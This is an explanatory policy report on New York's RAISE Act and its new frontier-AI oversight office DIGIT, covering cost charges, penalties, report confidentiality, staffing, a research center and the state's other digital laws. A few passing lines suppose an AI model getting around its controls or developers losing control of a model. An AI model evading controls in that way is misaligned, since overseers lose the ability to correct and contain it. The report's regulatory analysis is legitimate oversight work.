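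- If DFS divides the cost equally, each company pays $2.08 million. That is about 0.4 percent of the smallest company's revenue and 0.004 percent of the largest's.
- If DFS divides it by revenue, the smallest company pays $52,000 and the largest pays $5.2 million. Each pays about 0.01 percent of its revenue.

DFS would also have to decide which revenue to count. It could use worldwide revenue, as the act does to define a large developer, or only what a company earns in New York or from AI. For property insurers, the legislature made that choice itself. The state's Financial Services Law, reproduced by CounselStack, divides the department's costs among them in proportion to the premiums they receive on risks located in New York.

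Virtual currency businesses, which deal in assets such as Bitcoin, are a closer precedent. Until 2022, DFS could recover its costs only from companies regulated under the banking and insurance laws, although it also supervised virtual currency businesses. The legislature changed the law that year, and DFS adopted its final charging rule on April 17, 2023, according to Treliant's *New York State Department of Financial Services 23 NYCRR Part 102*. A similar delay would put the first AI charges well into 2027 or later. Section 1428 takes effect only on January 1, 2027, nine months into the fiscal year, so DIGIT had to start work with other funding.

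### DIGIT's fines and the attorney general's lawsuits

DIGIT can itself impose fines, after notice and a hearing, for two kinds of violation. A company that fails to file a disclosure statement, or to correct false information in one, faces a fine of $1,000 for each day the failure continues. A company that doesn't pay its charge on time faces a fine equal to the amount it owes.

The wording about unpaid charges is ambiguous. It could impose a penalty equal to the debt, so that a company that refuses to pay would owe double, or it could cover only the debt itself, in which case the company would lose little by waiting for DIGIT to hold a hearing. The text lists the amount among "civil penalties, fees, and costs," which doesn't settle which reading is correct. The same provision also refers to a "large frontier model," which the act never defines but which presumably means a frontier model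 belonging to a large frontier developer.

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or send a document the act requires, or produces one that falls short;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that never registered could face a lawsuit as well as DIGIT's daily fine, because a missing disclosure statement is arguably a document the company failed to send. Attorney General Letitia James has set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, StateScoop reported in November (*New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

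The table compares the maximum sums with the annual revenue of two companies, and shows roughly how long each company takes to earn them.

| Penalty | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| DIGIT's fine for a full year without registration: $365,000 | 0.07 percent (6 hours) | 0.0007 percent (4 minutes) |
| First violation, in court: $1 million | 0.2 percent (18 hours) | 0.002 percent (11 minutes) |
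| Each later violation, in court: $3 million | 0.6 percent (2 days) | 0.006 percent (32 minutes) |

If a developer sent none of its four quarterly summaries in a year, and a court treated each missing summary as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $10 million. That is 2 percent of the smaller company's revenue, enough to matter, but only 0.02 percent of the larger one's. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably deter a company of that size more than the fine. DIGIT's own fines would not deter even a company at the threshold. If DFS split its costs equally, as in the example above, the smallest company's yearly charge would be more than five times the fine for a whole year without registration.

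Private citizens cannot sue under the act. Someone injured by a frontier model could still bring another claim, such as negligence, because the act preserves rights and remedies under other laws. The act also lets a large developer argue in its defense that someone or something else was responsible for the harm.

### Smaller developers

Lawyers at Davis Polk also read the duty to report incidents as covering all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. But section 1427 allows penalties only against large developers, and DIGIT's fines concern registration, from which smaller developers are exempt. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would therefore break the law but not face a fine under it.

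New York's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although the danger from a model does not depend on its owner's sales. This gap may not be deliberate, since the wording closely follows California's SB 53, which limits its civil penalty in the same way. It could also reflect a wish to spare young companies.

The attorney general may also be able to use New York's Executive Law, which allows lawsuits against businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law and lets the court order them to stop. Since the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place, the attorney general could try suing a smaller developer that repeatedly failed to report. The Executive Law would be a poor fit for a case in which a company hid one serious incident.

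### What the office cannot do

The act does not empower DIGIT to approve models before release, test them, or order a company to stop training, using or selling them. If DIGIT read a large developer's summary of the risks and thought the release was reckless, it could alert other authorities and recommend a change in the law.

DIGIT also lacks an express power to inspect a company's premises, demand its internal records or question its staff. The three contacts in a disclosure statement are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, but the text does not require the company to answer. DIGIT might write a rule requiring answers, since that would be a kind of reporting, but a company could challenge the rule.

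DFS's power to examine banks and insurers comes from the banking and insurance laws. The RAISE Act is part of the general business law and contains no comparable power. In January 2026, before the final text became law, lawyers at Jones Walker told developers to expect scrutiny as intense as DFS's cybersecurity examinations of financial companies, with detailed document requests and settlements that could force changes in how they operate. DFS's habits may well carry over, even without the same power.

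Proposals to strengthen the office followed within months. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a plan for a second act that would let regulators examine more closely how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and perhaps limit the computing power companies use. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that Hochul had said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch." The existing act requires no such shutdown mechanism, and the additional requirements it mentions all concern reporting and publication, so mandating one would almost certainly need new legislation.

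### Who can read the reports

New York's public records law, article six of the Public Officers Law, generally lets anyone request documents from a state agency. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and quarterly summaries, including copies that DIGIT passes to other agencies. (The exemption for the summaries refers to reports under section 1421, apparently by mistake, since the duty to send them is in section 1422.) The Act does not exempt disclosure statements, so a journalist could request one, although the records law has general exceptions, such as for trade secrets.

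The public will therefore learn little about particular incidents from DIGIT. If a developer reported a serious failure in January 2027, the first official account might not appear until the 2028 report, which would not name the company. The act requires DIGIT to send that report to politicians. It does not mention publishing the report, but it does not exempt the report from public records requests. Companies are also hard to keep anonymous when there are so few of them, so if DIGIT reviews only one or two incidents in a year, it may have to describe them so vaguely that readers learn almost nothing.

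This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether DIGIT is doing its job. Researchers and rival developers also lose the chance to learn from a failure before it happens again elsewhere, and customers may keep using a model without knowing it was involved in a failure.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report on stolen model weights, or on how a model got around its controls, could help someone repeat the attack. A company reporting within 72 hours may also get important facts wrong. Companies also make the initial decision about whether an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, so if every report were immediately made public, they would have a strong incentive to interpret that definition narrowly.

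These arguments support delaying publication more than keeping reports secret permanently. Most of the security risk passes once a company has fixed the weakness, and by then the company can also correct its early mistakes. Section 1429 may allow DIGIT to require developers to publish an account of an incident after a set period. The exemption only allows DIGIT to refuse requests for incident reports, and does not expressly forbid a public warning about an urgent danger. The rules for the quarterly summaries are stricter, because DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to restrict access to authorized staff.

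### Sharing reports with other states

DIGIT could make more use of confidential reports by sharing them with other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan argues that some of the most serious risks may appear before a model reaches the public, because AI companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. A regulator in another state could not detect such a risk from the public version.

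The act's text supports Narayan's claim that New York needs no new law to send the reports. DIGIT can transmit both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities," and nothing in the act limits that phrase to New York. Because New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, DIGIT could also alert Californian officials well before a developer had to.

Receiving the reports is more complicated. New York's exemption applies to New York's records law, and an agency in another state would have to answer requests under its own. If that law had no similar exemption, a report withheld in New York might become public in the other state. DIGIT's duty to restrict access to the summaries also gets harder to meet as more people receive them. DIGIT could start by sharing incident reports with states that already protect such documents, and share the summaries only after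 agreeing on terms with each recipient.

### Why the Department of Financial Services

New York chose a regulator that supervises companies, while California assigned oversight of SB 53 to its Office of Emergency Services, which normally responds to disasters.

The first is cybersecurity. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) adopted security requirements for financial companies on March 1, 2017, according to its *Cybersecurity Resource Center*. The rules require companies to report certain cybersecurity incidents to DFS within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. DFS therefore already has staff who handle urgent reports from companies that may not yet know what went wrong. It also penalizes companies that break the rules. In 2026, the money transfer company Order Express agreed to pay $250,000 for violations that came to light after a 2022 ransomware attack,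 according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*.

DFS has also built up supervision of a new technology before. Asrow (2026) led the department's virtual currency team before becoming its acting head in October 2025. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, she told legislators that under her leadership the team had tripled in size, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. She also called New York's system the strongest in the world, though she was assessing her own program. The growth in staff and penalties shows that DFS can expand into a technical field when it has the money and the legal powers.

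DFS's existing work increasingly involves AI. In 2024, it issued guidance on AI in insurance pricing, in customer service at virtual currency companies, and in cybersecurity. More recently, it told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model can be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. Information from developers about what their models can do would help the staff who give that advice, if DIGIT let them see it. DFS also bills the industries it supervises, so it has experience with the kind of charge that funds DIGIT.

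Asrow told legislators that DIGIT would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS." The statute makes it less independent than that suggests, since the office answers to the DFS superintendent and DFS bills the developers. DIGIT gains established systems and experienced colleagues, but it may have to compete for attention with banking and insurance, where DFS runs much larger programs and faces far more public pressure over prices.

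DIGIT has less power over AI developers than DFS has over virtual currency businesses. A virtual currency business generally needs a DFS license to operate in New York, and DFS can examine the business and revoke its license. Much of the department's reputation for toughness depends on the threat of revocation. DIGIT can register an AI developer but cannot refuse to register it, so the office will have to rely much more on the company's cooperation and on the attorney general's willingness to sue.

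## How far has the office been set up?

By early December 2026, DIGIT had a budget, a deputy director and a registration portal for large developers. It apparently still had no director, and it had yet to hire or borrow most of the technical expertise it needs. A state-backed research center at Binghamton University is meant to provide some of it, and the attorney general is building a separate unit to handle lawsuits.

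### Money and posts

Asrow described the office to legislators on February 26, 2026, in DFS's prepared testimony on the governor's budget. The nine-page statement covers DIGIT in two sentences, in a passage about protecting consumers online. Asrow repeated Hochul's description of a central body for digital safety and gave no budget or staffing figures. She did not mention the RAISE Act, although the Senate had passed the bill's final text a month earlier.

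Legislators then gave DIGIT $10.4 million for the year that began in April, about half of what Hochul had requested. The budget was late, and the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) is dated May 27, eight weeks after the deadline, so DFS probably could not be sure of the amount before then.

Neither Asrow's testimony nor the press reports on DIGIT's first appointment give a planned headcount. Two other state figures allow a rough estimate of how many people $10.4 million could support for a full year:

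- The same budget provides $1.7 million for ten new enforcement posts at the state's cannabis regulator, or $170,000 each. At that rate DIGIT could afford about 60 people.
- A year earlier, Hochul proposed $471 million to run DFS with a workforce of 1,441, according to PEF's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025). That is about $327,000 per employee once offices, technology and other costs are included, and would give DIGIT about 32 people.

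The lower figure is probably more accurate, because a new office has to pay for computer systems and outside advice as well as salaries. Even so, 32 people would be a large team to supervise a handful of companies.

DIGIT is unlikely to need all the money this year, because it made its first full-time hire almost halfway through the fiscal year. If another 20 people had started on October 1, they would have cost about $3.3 million by the end of March, even at the higher rate. For now, slow hiring is a bigger obstacle than the legislature's cut.

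### The first full-time hire

Hochul announced that hire, Marc Gilman, at a news conference in Manhattan on September 21. He became deputy director, responsible for overseeing the rollout of the RAISE Act, Spangler reported. Gilman, a technology lawyer, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in Santa Barbara, California. He also teaches compliance as an adjunct professor at Fordham Law School.

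His compliance experience suits much of the work. Compliance officers turn legal requirements into company procedures and check that they are followed, so he should be quick to spot a safety framework written to satisfy the law only on paper. That experience is less obviously useful for judging whether a developer has properly tested a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. For that, DIGIT needs people who have built or tested such models, and specialists in the relevant dangers.

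Gilman's assignment is also much narrower than the role Asrow described for the office in February. His job is to put one law into effect, and the announcement gave him no responsibility for children's online safety, data brokers or the other subjects Hochul had associated with DIGIT.

The appointment came nine months after Hochul and the legislature agreed to create the office, and 102 days before the act takes effect. DFS can hire faster than that. Asrow testified that its insurance fraud bureau had grown by 28 percent in six months, and according to PEF, the department expected to fill 244 positions across all its programs in 2025-26. The timing of the final law (March 27) and the budget (late May) explains part of the delay, but nearly four more months passed before Hochul introduced Gilman.

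Neither Spangler's report nor the November accounts of the portal's opening mention a director. The DFS superintendent can make decisions during the vacancy, because the statute places the office under the superintendent. Harder decisions may still be delayed, since a deputy might reasonably prefer to leave a contested question, such as how to divide the office's costs among developers, to the future director.

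The phrase "first full-time hire" suggests that DFS employees had been setting up the office alongside their other duties. They may well continue to do so, which makes it hard to say how many people work on the RAISE Act.

### The registration portal

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported, citing DFS, that DIGIT opened its portal on November 10. Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, which gave them 52 days from the opening. That should be enough, since the law mainly requires names, addresses, owners and contacts.

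DFS had recent experience building such systems. Insurers already use its online service, DFS Connect, to submit filings and renew licenses. In February, the department began running its examinations of banks and virtual currency companies through it.

EconoTimes names no company that has registered or promised to register. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are almost certain to qualify, since each has revenue far above $500 million and trains some of the largest models. DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders will be able to see whether an expected company is missing.

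A missing name would not prove that a company had broken the law. Developers rarely disclose how much computing they used to train a model, and a company near the threshold could say it was below it. Without an express power to demand records, DIGIT would have to rely on outside estimates or the company's own answers.

DIGIT also needs channels for receiving incident reports and quarterly summaries. EconoTimes reports that DIGIT will oversee incident reporting but does not say that a channel has opened. The incident channel is more urgent because a developer that discovers an incident on January 1 would have until January 4 to report it, while the first quarterly summaries will probably not be due until around the end of March.

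### No sign yet of rules

The November accounts mention no draft or final rules under the RAISE Act. New York's administrative procedure law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule at least 60 days before adopting it. To have an ordinary rule in force on January 1, DIGIT would have had to publish the proposal by about November 2, a week before the portal opened. An agency can adopt an emergency rule immediately if it justifies the urgency, but the rule initially lasts no more than 90 days.

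DIGIT will probably take at least as long to propose rules as DFS took to propose its rules on "buy now, pay later" loans. The state passed a law on those loans in 2025, and Asrow told legislators that the department had introduced its proposed regulations the week she testified. DFS was already established and had staff experienced in consumer lending, whereas DIGIT is a new office with one announced full-time employee.

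Developers can manage without rules at first, because the act sets out most of their duties and DIGIT needs only a form to register developers. But they have no official answer to the questions the act leaves open, including how DFS will calculate their share of the costs and whether a partly trained model counts as a frontier model. For the first months of 2027, each company will have to follow its own lawyers' reading of the act. As a result, the companies' quarterly summaries may differ so much in scope and detail that DIGIT will struggle to compare them.

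### The research center at Binghamton

The state's main plan for technical expertise lies outside DFS. On January 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Donors gave $30 million, the largest academic gift in the university's history, and SUNY added $25 million in capital funding (Governor Hochul's office, *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center*, 2026). Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, led the donors.

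The January release did not connect the center with DIGIT or the RAISE Act. Hochul said the center would give New Yorkers confidence in how AI was developed and used, "particularly in public sector applications," which suggests that it would study the AI that governments use.

By the formal launch on November 10, the center had grown into a statewide network, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, meant to evaluate the safety and security of the most advanced models. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a staff report by the local news site FingerLakes1, quoted Hochul as saying, "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." The center will also develop measurements and standards for other researchers and policymakers. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) added that it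 would train AI safety experts, of whom DIGIT will need several.

CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that the center's researchers will examine whether AI systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. The center also plans to recruit nationally in fields including the mathematical limits of AI, the behavior of systems that act on their own, hardware security and biosecurity.

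The center's interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research. Neither works at Binghamton. Both are computer scientists who have worked on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as intended, which is another of the center's planned fields. In January, the governor's office promised an immediate national search for permanent leaders. Ten months later, neither the center nor DIGIT had a permanent leader.

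Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026) explains that the more than 80 researchers Hochul cites will stay at their home institutions and use computers provided by the Empire AI consortium. They are not a staff of 80, and most presumably have teaching and other research to do. This network gives the state a wide choice of specialists to consult, but a professor who can spare one day a week cannot replace a full-time evaluator when a developer reports an emergency.

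The funding is also smaller than it first looks. Spread over five years, the $55 million from the donors and SUNY would come to $11 million a year, close to DIGIT's own budget. Capital funding generally pays for buildings and equipment, not salaries, though the November announcement mentioned further state support for operations. By comparison, the British government started the body that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023.

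The new AI safety research center will work with DIGIT at the state's request, according to the FingerLakes1 report. Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* describes its task as testing and evaluating "advanced AI systems and safety frameworks." These presumably include the frameworks that large developers must publish from January.

Researchers who can test AI models would be useful to DIGIT. For example, a developer's framework might set a threshold for dangerous cyberattack skills, and the developer might report that its new model falls below it. A lawyer can confirm that the threshold exists and that the developer published a result, but a researcher with access to the model can run similar tests to check the result.

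The center can test any model that a developer sells to the public, but the RAISE Act gives neither the center nor DIGIT a right to examine unreleased models. The British institute has tested models before release because developers agreed to it. New York's researchers would need similar agreements, and a company that can withdraw its cooperation has some influence over the extent of the testing.

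Confidentiality is another obstacle. DIGIT can share confidential reports with government bodies, which arguably include Binghamton, a state university. Columbia and Cornell are private, so the center's co-directors might not be allowed to read the reports that DIGIT most needs help with. They could review the published frameworks, minus the companies' redactions.

The governor's office called the center the first independent AI research center at any public university in the United States. Whether this is true depends heavily on what "independent" means, since the University of California, Berkeley, also a public university, has had a Center for Human-Compatible AI since 2016, funded largely by philanthropy.

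The New York center seems reasonably independent of AI developers. The announcements mention no money from them, and its researchers hold university posts that do not depend on a company's approval. But the January release names only one of the donors, Secunda. University computer scientists often receive research grants or consulting fees from technology companies, and none of the announcements explains how the center will handle such conflicts of interest. A published list of its donors and its researchers' outside income would largely settle whether it is independent.

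The center is less independent of the state. Hochul launched it, SUNY helps pay for it, and the state will ask it for advice. Secunda, who led the donors, also chairs the board of Empire AI, which supplies the center's computers. These ties could make researchers slower to criticize DIGIT or to say that the RAISE Act is not working, though they give the center little reason to be lenient with AI companies. Academic freedom offers some protection if the researchers can publish without the state's consent.

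### The attorney general's unit

On November 17, a week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. According to EconoTimes, the unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the attorney general's office, and develop policy proposals. Its incoming head is Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, which handles consumer fraud, antitrust and technology cases. James said hiring was under way.

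Since DIGIT depends on the attorney general to seek the act's larger penalties, a dedicated unit gives Gilman a clear point of contact. But two new teams will now be competing to hire people who understand both AI and regulation, and both will be offering state salaries. The leading AI companies want many of the same people and can pay them several times as much.

ASSET has less to do on the first day than DIGIT. The attorney general can't sue until a developer breaks the law, and a case built on technical evidence could take months to prepare, so Phillips can probably hire through the spring without missing much.

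### A portal for whistleblowers

James's office had already issued an alert in mid-September about a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reported in the article on Gilman's appointment.

An engineer who believes a company has concealed an incident now has somewhere to take the evidence. The RAISE Act does not protect employees who do so, but New York's general labor law forbids employers from retaliating against workers who tell a public body about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In most cases the worker must first try to alert the employer.

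That law protects employees less reliably than a clause written for AI would. An engineer may have good reason to think a model is dangerous but be unable to point to a broken law or a "specific" danger. Many employees of the big developers also work in California and would look first to that state's protections.

Tips sent through the portal go to the attorney general, so DIGIT will learn of them only if James's staff pass them on. The two offices should agree before January on how to share tips, since a tip might contradict a developer's report of the same incident.

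### Is DIGIT ready for January?

One capable administrator could keep DIGIT's records in order. If ten large developers register, the office will have ten disclosure statements to process, ten frameworks to read and about 40 quarterly summaries a year, fewer than one a week. Incident reports should be rare because the act defines reportable incidents narrowly.

The closest American comparison is probably the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in November 2020. Its budget soon reached $10 million a year, which is similar to DIGIT's, but it had to oversee how thousands of businesses handled personal data. DIGIT therefore has much more money for each company it supervises. The California agency named its first executive director after 11 months, and its first major rules, due in July 2022, took effect in March 2023. DIGIT has also gone about 11 months without a director,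 so its slow start is not unusual for a new regulator.

But DIGIT's job is harder than its small caseload suggests. If a developer reports that it has lost control of a model, someone at DIGIT must understand the report well enough to decide within hours whether to warn other agencies. Keeping one qualified person on duty at all times would take more than four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. DFS staff who handle urgent cybersecurity reports from banks could cover some of those hours, though they would need training in how AI models fail.

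On the public evidence, DIGIT can register developers on time. It probably could not assess a serious technical incident in January without outside help, and the confidentiality rules limit whom it can ask. It could get help quickly by hiring some of the Binghamton center's researchers as consultants, under contracts that require them to keep information confidential and disclose any ties to developers. DFS already uses contract staff, and PEF's summary of its 2025-26 budget lists the equivalent of about 95 contract employees.

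## Does the office oversee New York's older digital laws?

No, DIGIT administers only the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James still enforces New York's earlier laws on social media, children's data, algorithmic pricing, AI companions and AI-generated performers.

The announcement suggested a broader role for the office. The Ogletree Deakins summary in National Law Review described plans for an office "to oversee the implementation and enforcement" of the state's AI and digital technology laws. By January 13, 2026, Hochul had signed at least six such laws besides the RAISE Act.

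| Law | Main duty | In effect from | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE for Kids Act | Get a parent's consent before showing a minor a personalized feed | January 25, 2027 | $5,000 per violation |
| Child Data Protection Act | Limit the collection and use of minors' personal data | June 20, 2025 | $5,000 per violation |
| Social media warning-label law | Show users mental-health warnings | January 1, 2027 | $5,000 per violation |
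| Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price | November 10, 2025 | $1,000 per violation |
| AI companion law | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and remind users that they are not talking to a person | November 5, 2025 | $15,000 per day |
| Synthetic performer law | Disclose AI-generated performers in advertisements | June 2026 | $1,000 for a first violation, then $5,000 |

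### Children and social media

The Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act restricts feeds that a platform personalizes with information about the user or the user's device. Before showing such a feed, the platform must establish that the user is an adult or get a parent's verifiable consent. The platform needs separate permission to notify a minor about the feed between midnight and 6 a.m. Minors without parental consent can still use the platform, search it and see posts from accounts they follow.

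Hochul signed the SAFE for Kids Act in June 2024, but it could not take effect until the attorney general had written rules. The attorney general's office released the final version on July 28, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). The rules apply to platforms whose users spend at least 20 percent of their time there on personalized feeds, measured over six months. A platform must offer at least one way to prove age without a government ID, and must delete or de-identify the information users provide to prove their age once it has served that purpose.

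The trade group NetChoice asked a federal court in Manhattan on November 23 to block the act. It argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and that the age checks burden the privacy of adults who want personalized feeds, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026), a staff report by FingerLakes1. The state says the act addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on a platform. In September 2025, the federal appeals court that covers California let most of that state's similar law stand. That helps New York's case, but the decision does not bind judges in Manhattan.

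The Child Data Protection Act, which Hochul signed with the SAFE for Kids Act, covers websites, apps and connected devices that are aimed at minors or whose operators know that a user is under 18. Unless a user aged 13 to 17 gives informed consent, an operator may collect and use only the personal data it strictly needs for purposes listed in the act, such as providing the service the user asked for. For children under 13, the operator must follow the federal children's privacy law, which generally requires a parent's consent.

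The warning-label law dates from December 2025 and applies to platforms with features such as endless scrolling and autoplay videos. NetChoice sued to block this law too, on November 13 (EconoTimes, *NetChoice Challenges New York’s Social Media Warning Law Before 2027 Start*, 2026). The group argues that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Mion, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, 2026). Courts are more willing to let a state require a company to publish undisputed facts than contested opinions, so the case may depend on how strongly research links these features to poor mental health.

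### Prices, companions and advertisements

The Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires covered businesses to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" near the price. The act does not prohibit setting prices this way. The attorney general must send a business a cease-and-desist letter before seeking a penalty. Retailers challenged the act in federal court before it took effect.

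The pricing law exempts insurers and many other financial companies, the businesses supervised by DIGIT's parent department, DFS. Even the department's older work therefore gives it little connection with the law.

Axios reported in January 2026 that James was investigating whether the grocery delivery company Instacart charged shoppers significantly different prices for the same products. Such differences do not by themselves break the disclosure law, because a company that varied its prices at random, without using personal data, would not have to post the notice.

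The AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. An AI companion is a system designed to simulate a continuing human relationship. It remembers earlier conversations, asks questions about the user's feelings without prompting, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

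Hochul wrote to AI companion companies that November to tell them that the requirements were in force. She could remind companies of the law, but only James could take one to court for violating it.

Many developers of frontier models also run chatbots, so the same company may have duties under both the companion law and the RAISE Act. DIGIT would still learn little about the chatbots. If a companion chatbot mishandled a conversation with a suicidal user, the operator would normally not have to report it to DIGIT, because the failure would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

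The law on synthetic performers covers a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognizable as any real performer. An advertiser that knows it has used one must conspicuously disclose it, according to Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York* notes an exception for promotional material for expressive works such as films, television programs and video games.

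A companion measure on digital replicas of real people, by contrast, doesn't require any state office to act. It amended the state's right of publicity law, which lets people or their heirs sue over commercial use of a likeness. District attorneys usually prosecute crimes involving AI-generated child sexual abuse material, another subject on Hochul's January list. Even if DIGIT took over all six laws in the table, private plaintiffs and prosecutors would still handle some of the areas she described.

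### The attorney general as the main digital regulator

NetChoice named James, who has the power to enforce the laws, as the defendant in both of its lawsuits. A federal court will generally hear this kind of challenge only against an official with a role in enforcing the law.

James's authority has also grown since the first of these laws passed. The FAIR Business Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, lets the attorney general sue over unfair or abusive business conduct as well as deception. Private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception, according to a January update by the law firm Orrick (2026). The act also removed a court-imposed requirement that the attorney general show the conduct was aimed at consumers or affected the public at large. She can now use the statute to protect businesses and nonprofits too. If a company uses AI in a harmful way that none of the six laws covers,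 James may still have a claim.

The AI unit that James announced in November is closer to the office Hochul described in January than DIGIT is. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce the requirement that chatbots respond to users' suicidal thoughts, StateScoop reports. James's office also listed its powers over synthetic performers, data security, deceptive business practices and the distribution of intimate images, according to another FingerLakes1 report, *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The unit will be part of the Economic Justice Division and work with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, which already handles many of these cases.

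Press accounts of the unit's launch mention no completed case under the older laws. Two of the six laws have not yet taken effect, and the synthetic performer law is only six months old. Investigations can also last months before becoming public, so the lack of announced cases is weak evidence of inactivity.

The laws outside DIGIT's remit may well cost companies more than the RAISE Act, the one law inside it. A companion operator that ignored the companion law could owe more than $1 million by the 67th day, which exceeds the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation. Under the SAFE for Kids Act, a platform that showed restricted feeds to 600 children without consent could owe $3 million, if a court treated each child as a separate violation. That equals the RAISE Act's maximum for a repeat violation, and the largest platforms have far more than 600 young users in New York.

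### Where DIGIT's authority stops

The RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, authorizes DIGIT to implement and write rules for only that act. The older digital laws are in other parts of the state code, so DIGIT could not, for example, write a rule requiring AI companions to remind users every hour that they are not talking to a human.

The legislature does not appear to have given DIGIT more authority in another statute. It gave the office $10.4 million in the budget, but funding does not by itself authorize an office to fine companies or write rules for them. Spangler in September and EconoTimes in November mentioned only tasks under the RAISE Act when describing DIGIT's work.

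An executive order could not give DIGIT authority over these older laws. Under the state constitution, the legislature assigns new powers to state departments by law. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down a governor's order that required state employees to disclose their finances, because the legislature had not authorized it. Hochul can order DFS to cooperate with other agencies under her control, but she can't order James, whom voters elect separately, to hand over a case or consult DIGIT before suing.

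Hochul would therefore need a new statute to create the central body she described. The legislature has had chances to move toward one but has not taken them. In 2026, months after Hochul announced DIGIT, it passed another law on children's chatbots, which James lists among the laws her office can use.

There is a reasonable argument for giving DIGIT a larger role. The attorney general mostly acts after something has gone wrong, often in response to complaints. None of the six laws requires companies to send the state regular reports like those that large frontier developers must send to DIGIT. A supervisor in steady contact with AI companion companies could notice a weak suicide protocol before it failed. DFS has decades of experience with that kind of supervision, while the attorney general's office has little.

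The consistency argument that Tech:NYC made in January is weaker. Companies subject to these laws already have one main enforcer. If the legislature gave DIGIT a share of the work while James kept her role, companies would have to satisfy two offices that might disagree.

### What coordination could still achieve

DIGIT does not need a statute to talk to other agencies, lend them staff or publish advice. Suppose a shopping app popular with teenagers recommends products in a personalized feed, uses customers' data to adjust prices, advertises with an AI-generated human model and offers a chatbot that remembers each user. At least four of the older laws could apply, and the app company's lawyers might miss some of them.

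DIGIT could publish a guide to such overlaps that lists each law's start date and a contact for it. It could also take a company's questions first and pass them to the right bureau. That would save time for a small company without specialist lawyers and probably prevent some violations.

But the guide would have no legal force. If DIGIT told the company that its assistant was not a companion, James could disagree and sue. The company could cite DIGIT's advice to show good faith, and a judge might reduce the penalty, but New York courts rarely hold the state to one official's mistaken assurance. DIGIT could largely avoid this problem by issuing guidance jointly with the attorney general, though she would have to agree each time.

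Technical help may be more valuable than guidance, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. The law requires employers that rely heavily on automated tools to screen candidates to commission bias audits of those tools and notify the candidates, according to National Law Review. The city, not the state, enforces it. In December 2025, state auditors reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency already had the legal power to act, so experts from another office could have helped it without any new authority.

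James's staff could need similar help with the companion law. To find out whether a companion responds properly to suicidal users, someone has to design realistic test conversations, run them many times and judge the replies. DIGIT could help once it hires people who test AI models.

Australia's competition, communications, privacy and online safety regulators formed the Digital Platform Regulators Forum in 2022 to share information and work on common problems. The forum makes no binding decisions and leaves each member's powers unchanged. Its joint papers, on subjects such as algorithms and large language models, help the four regulators work from the same understanding. New York has less need of such a forum for the six older laws because a single office enforces them, but DIGIT and the attorney general could use one for the RAISE Act.

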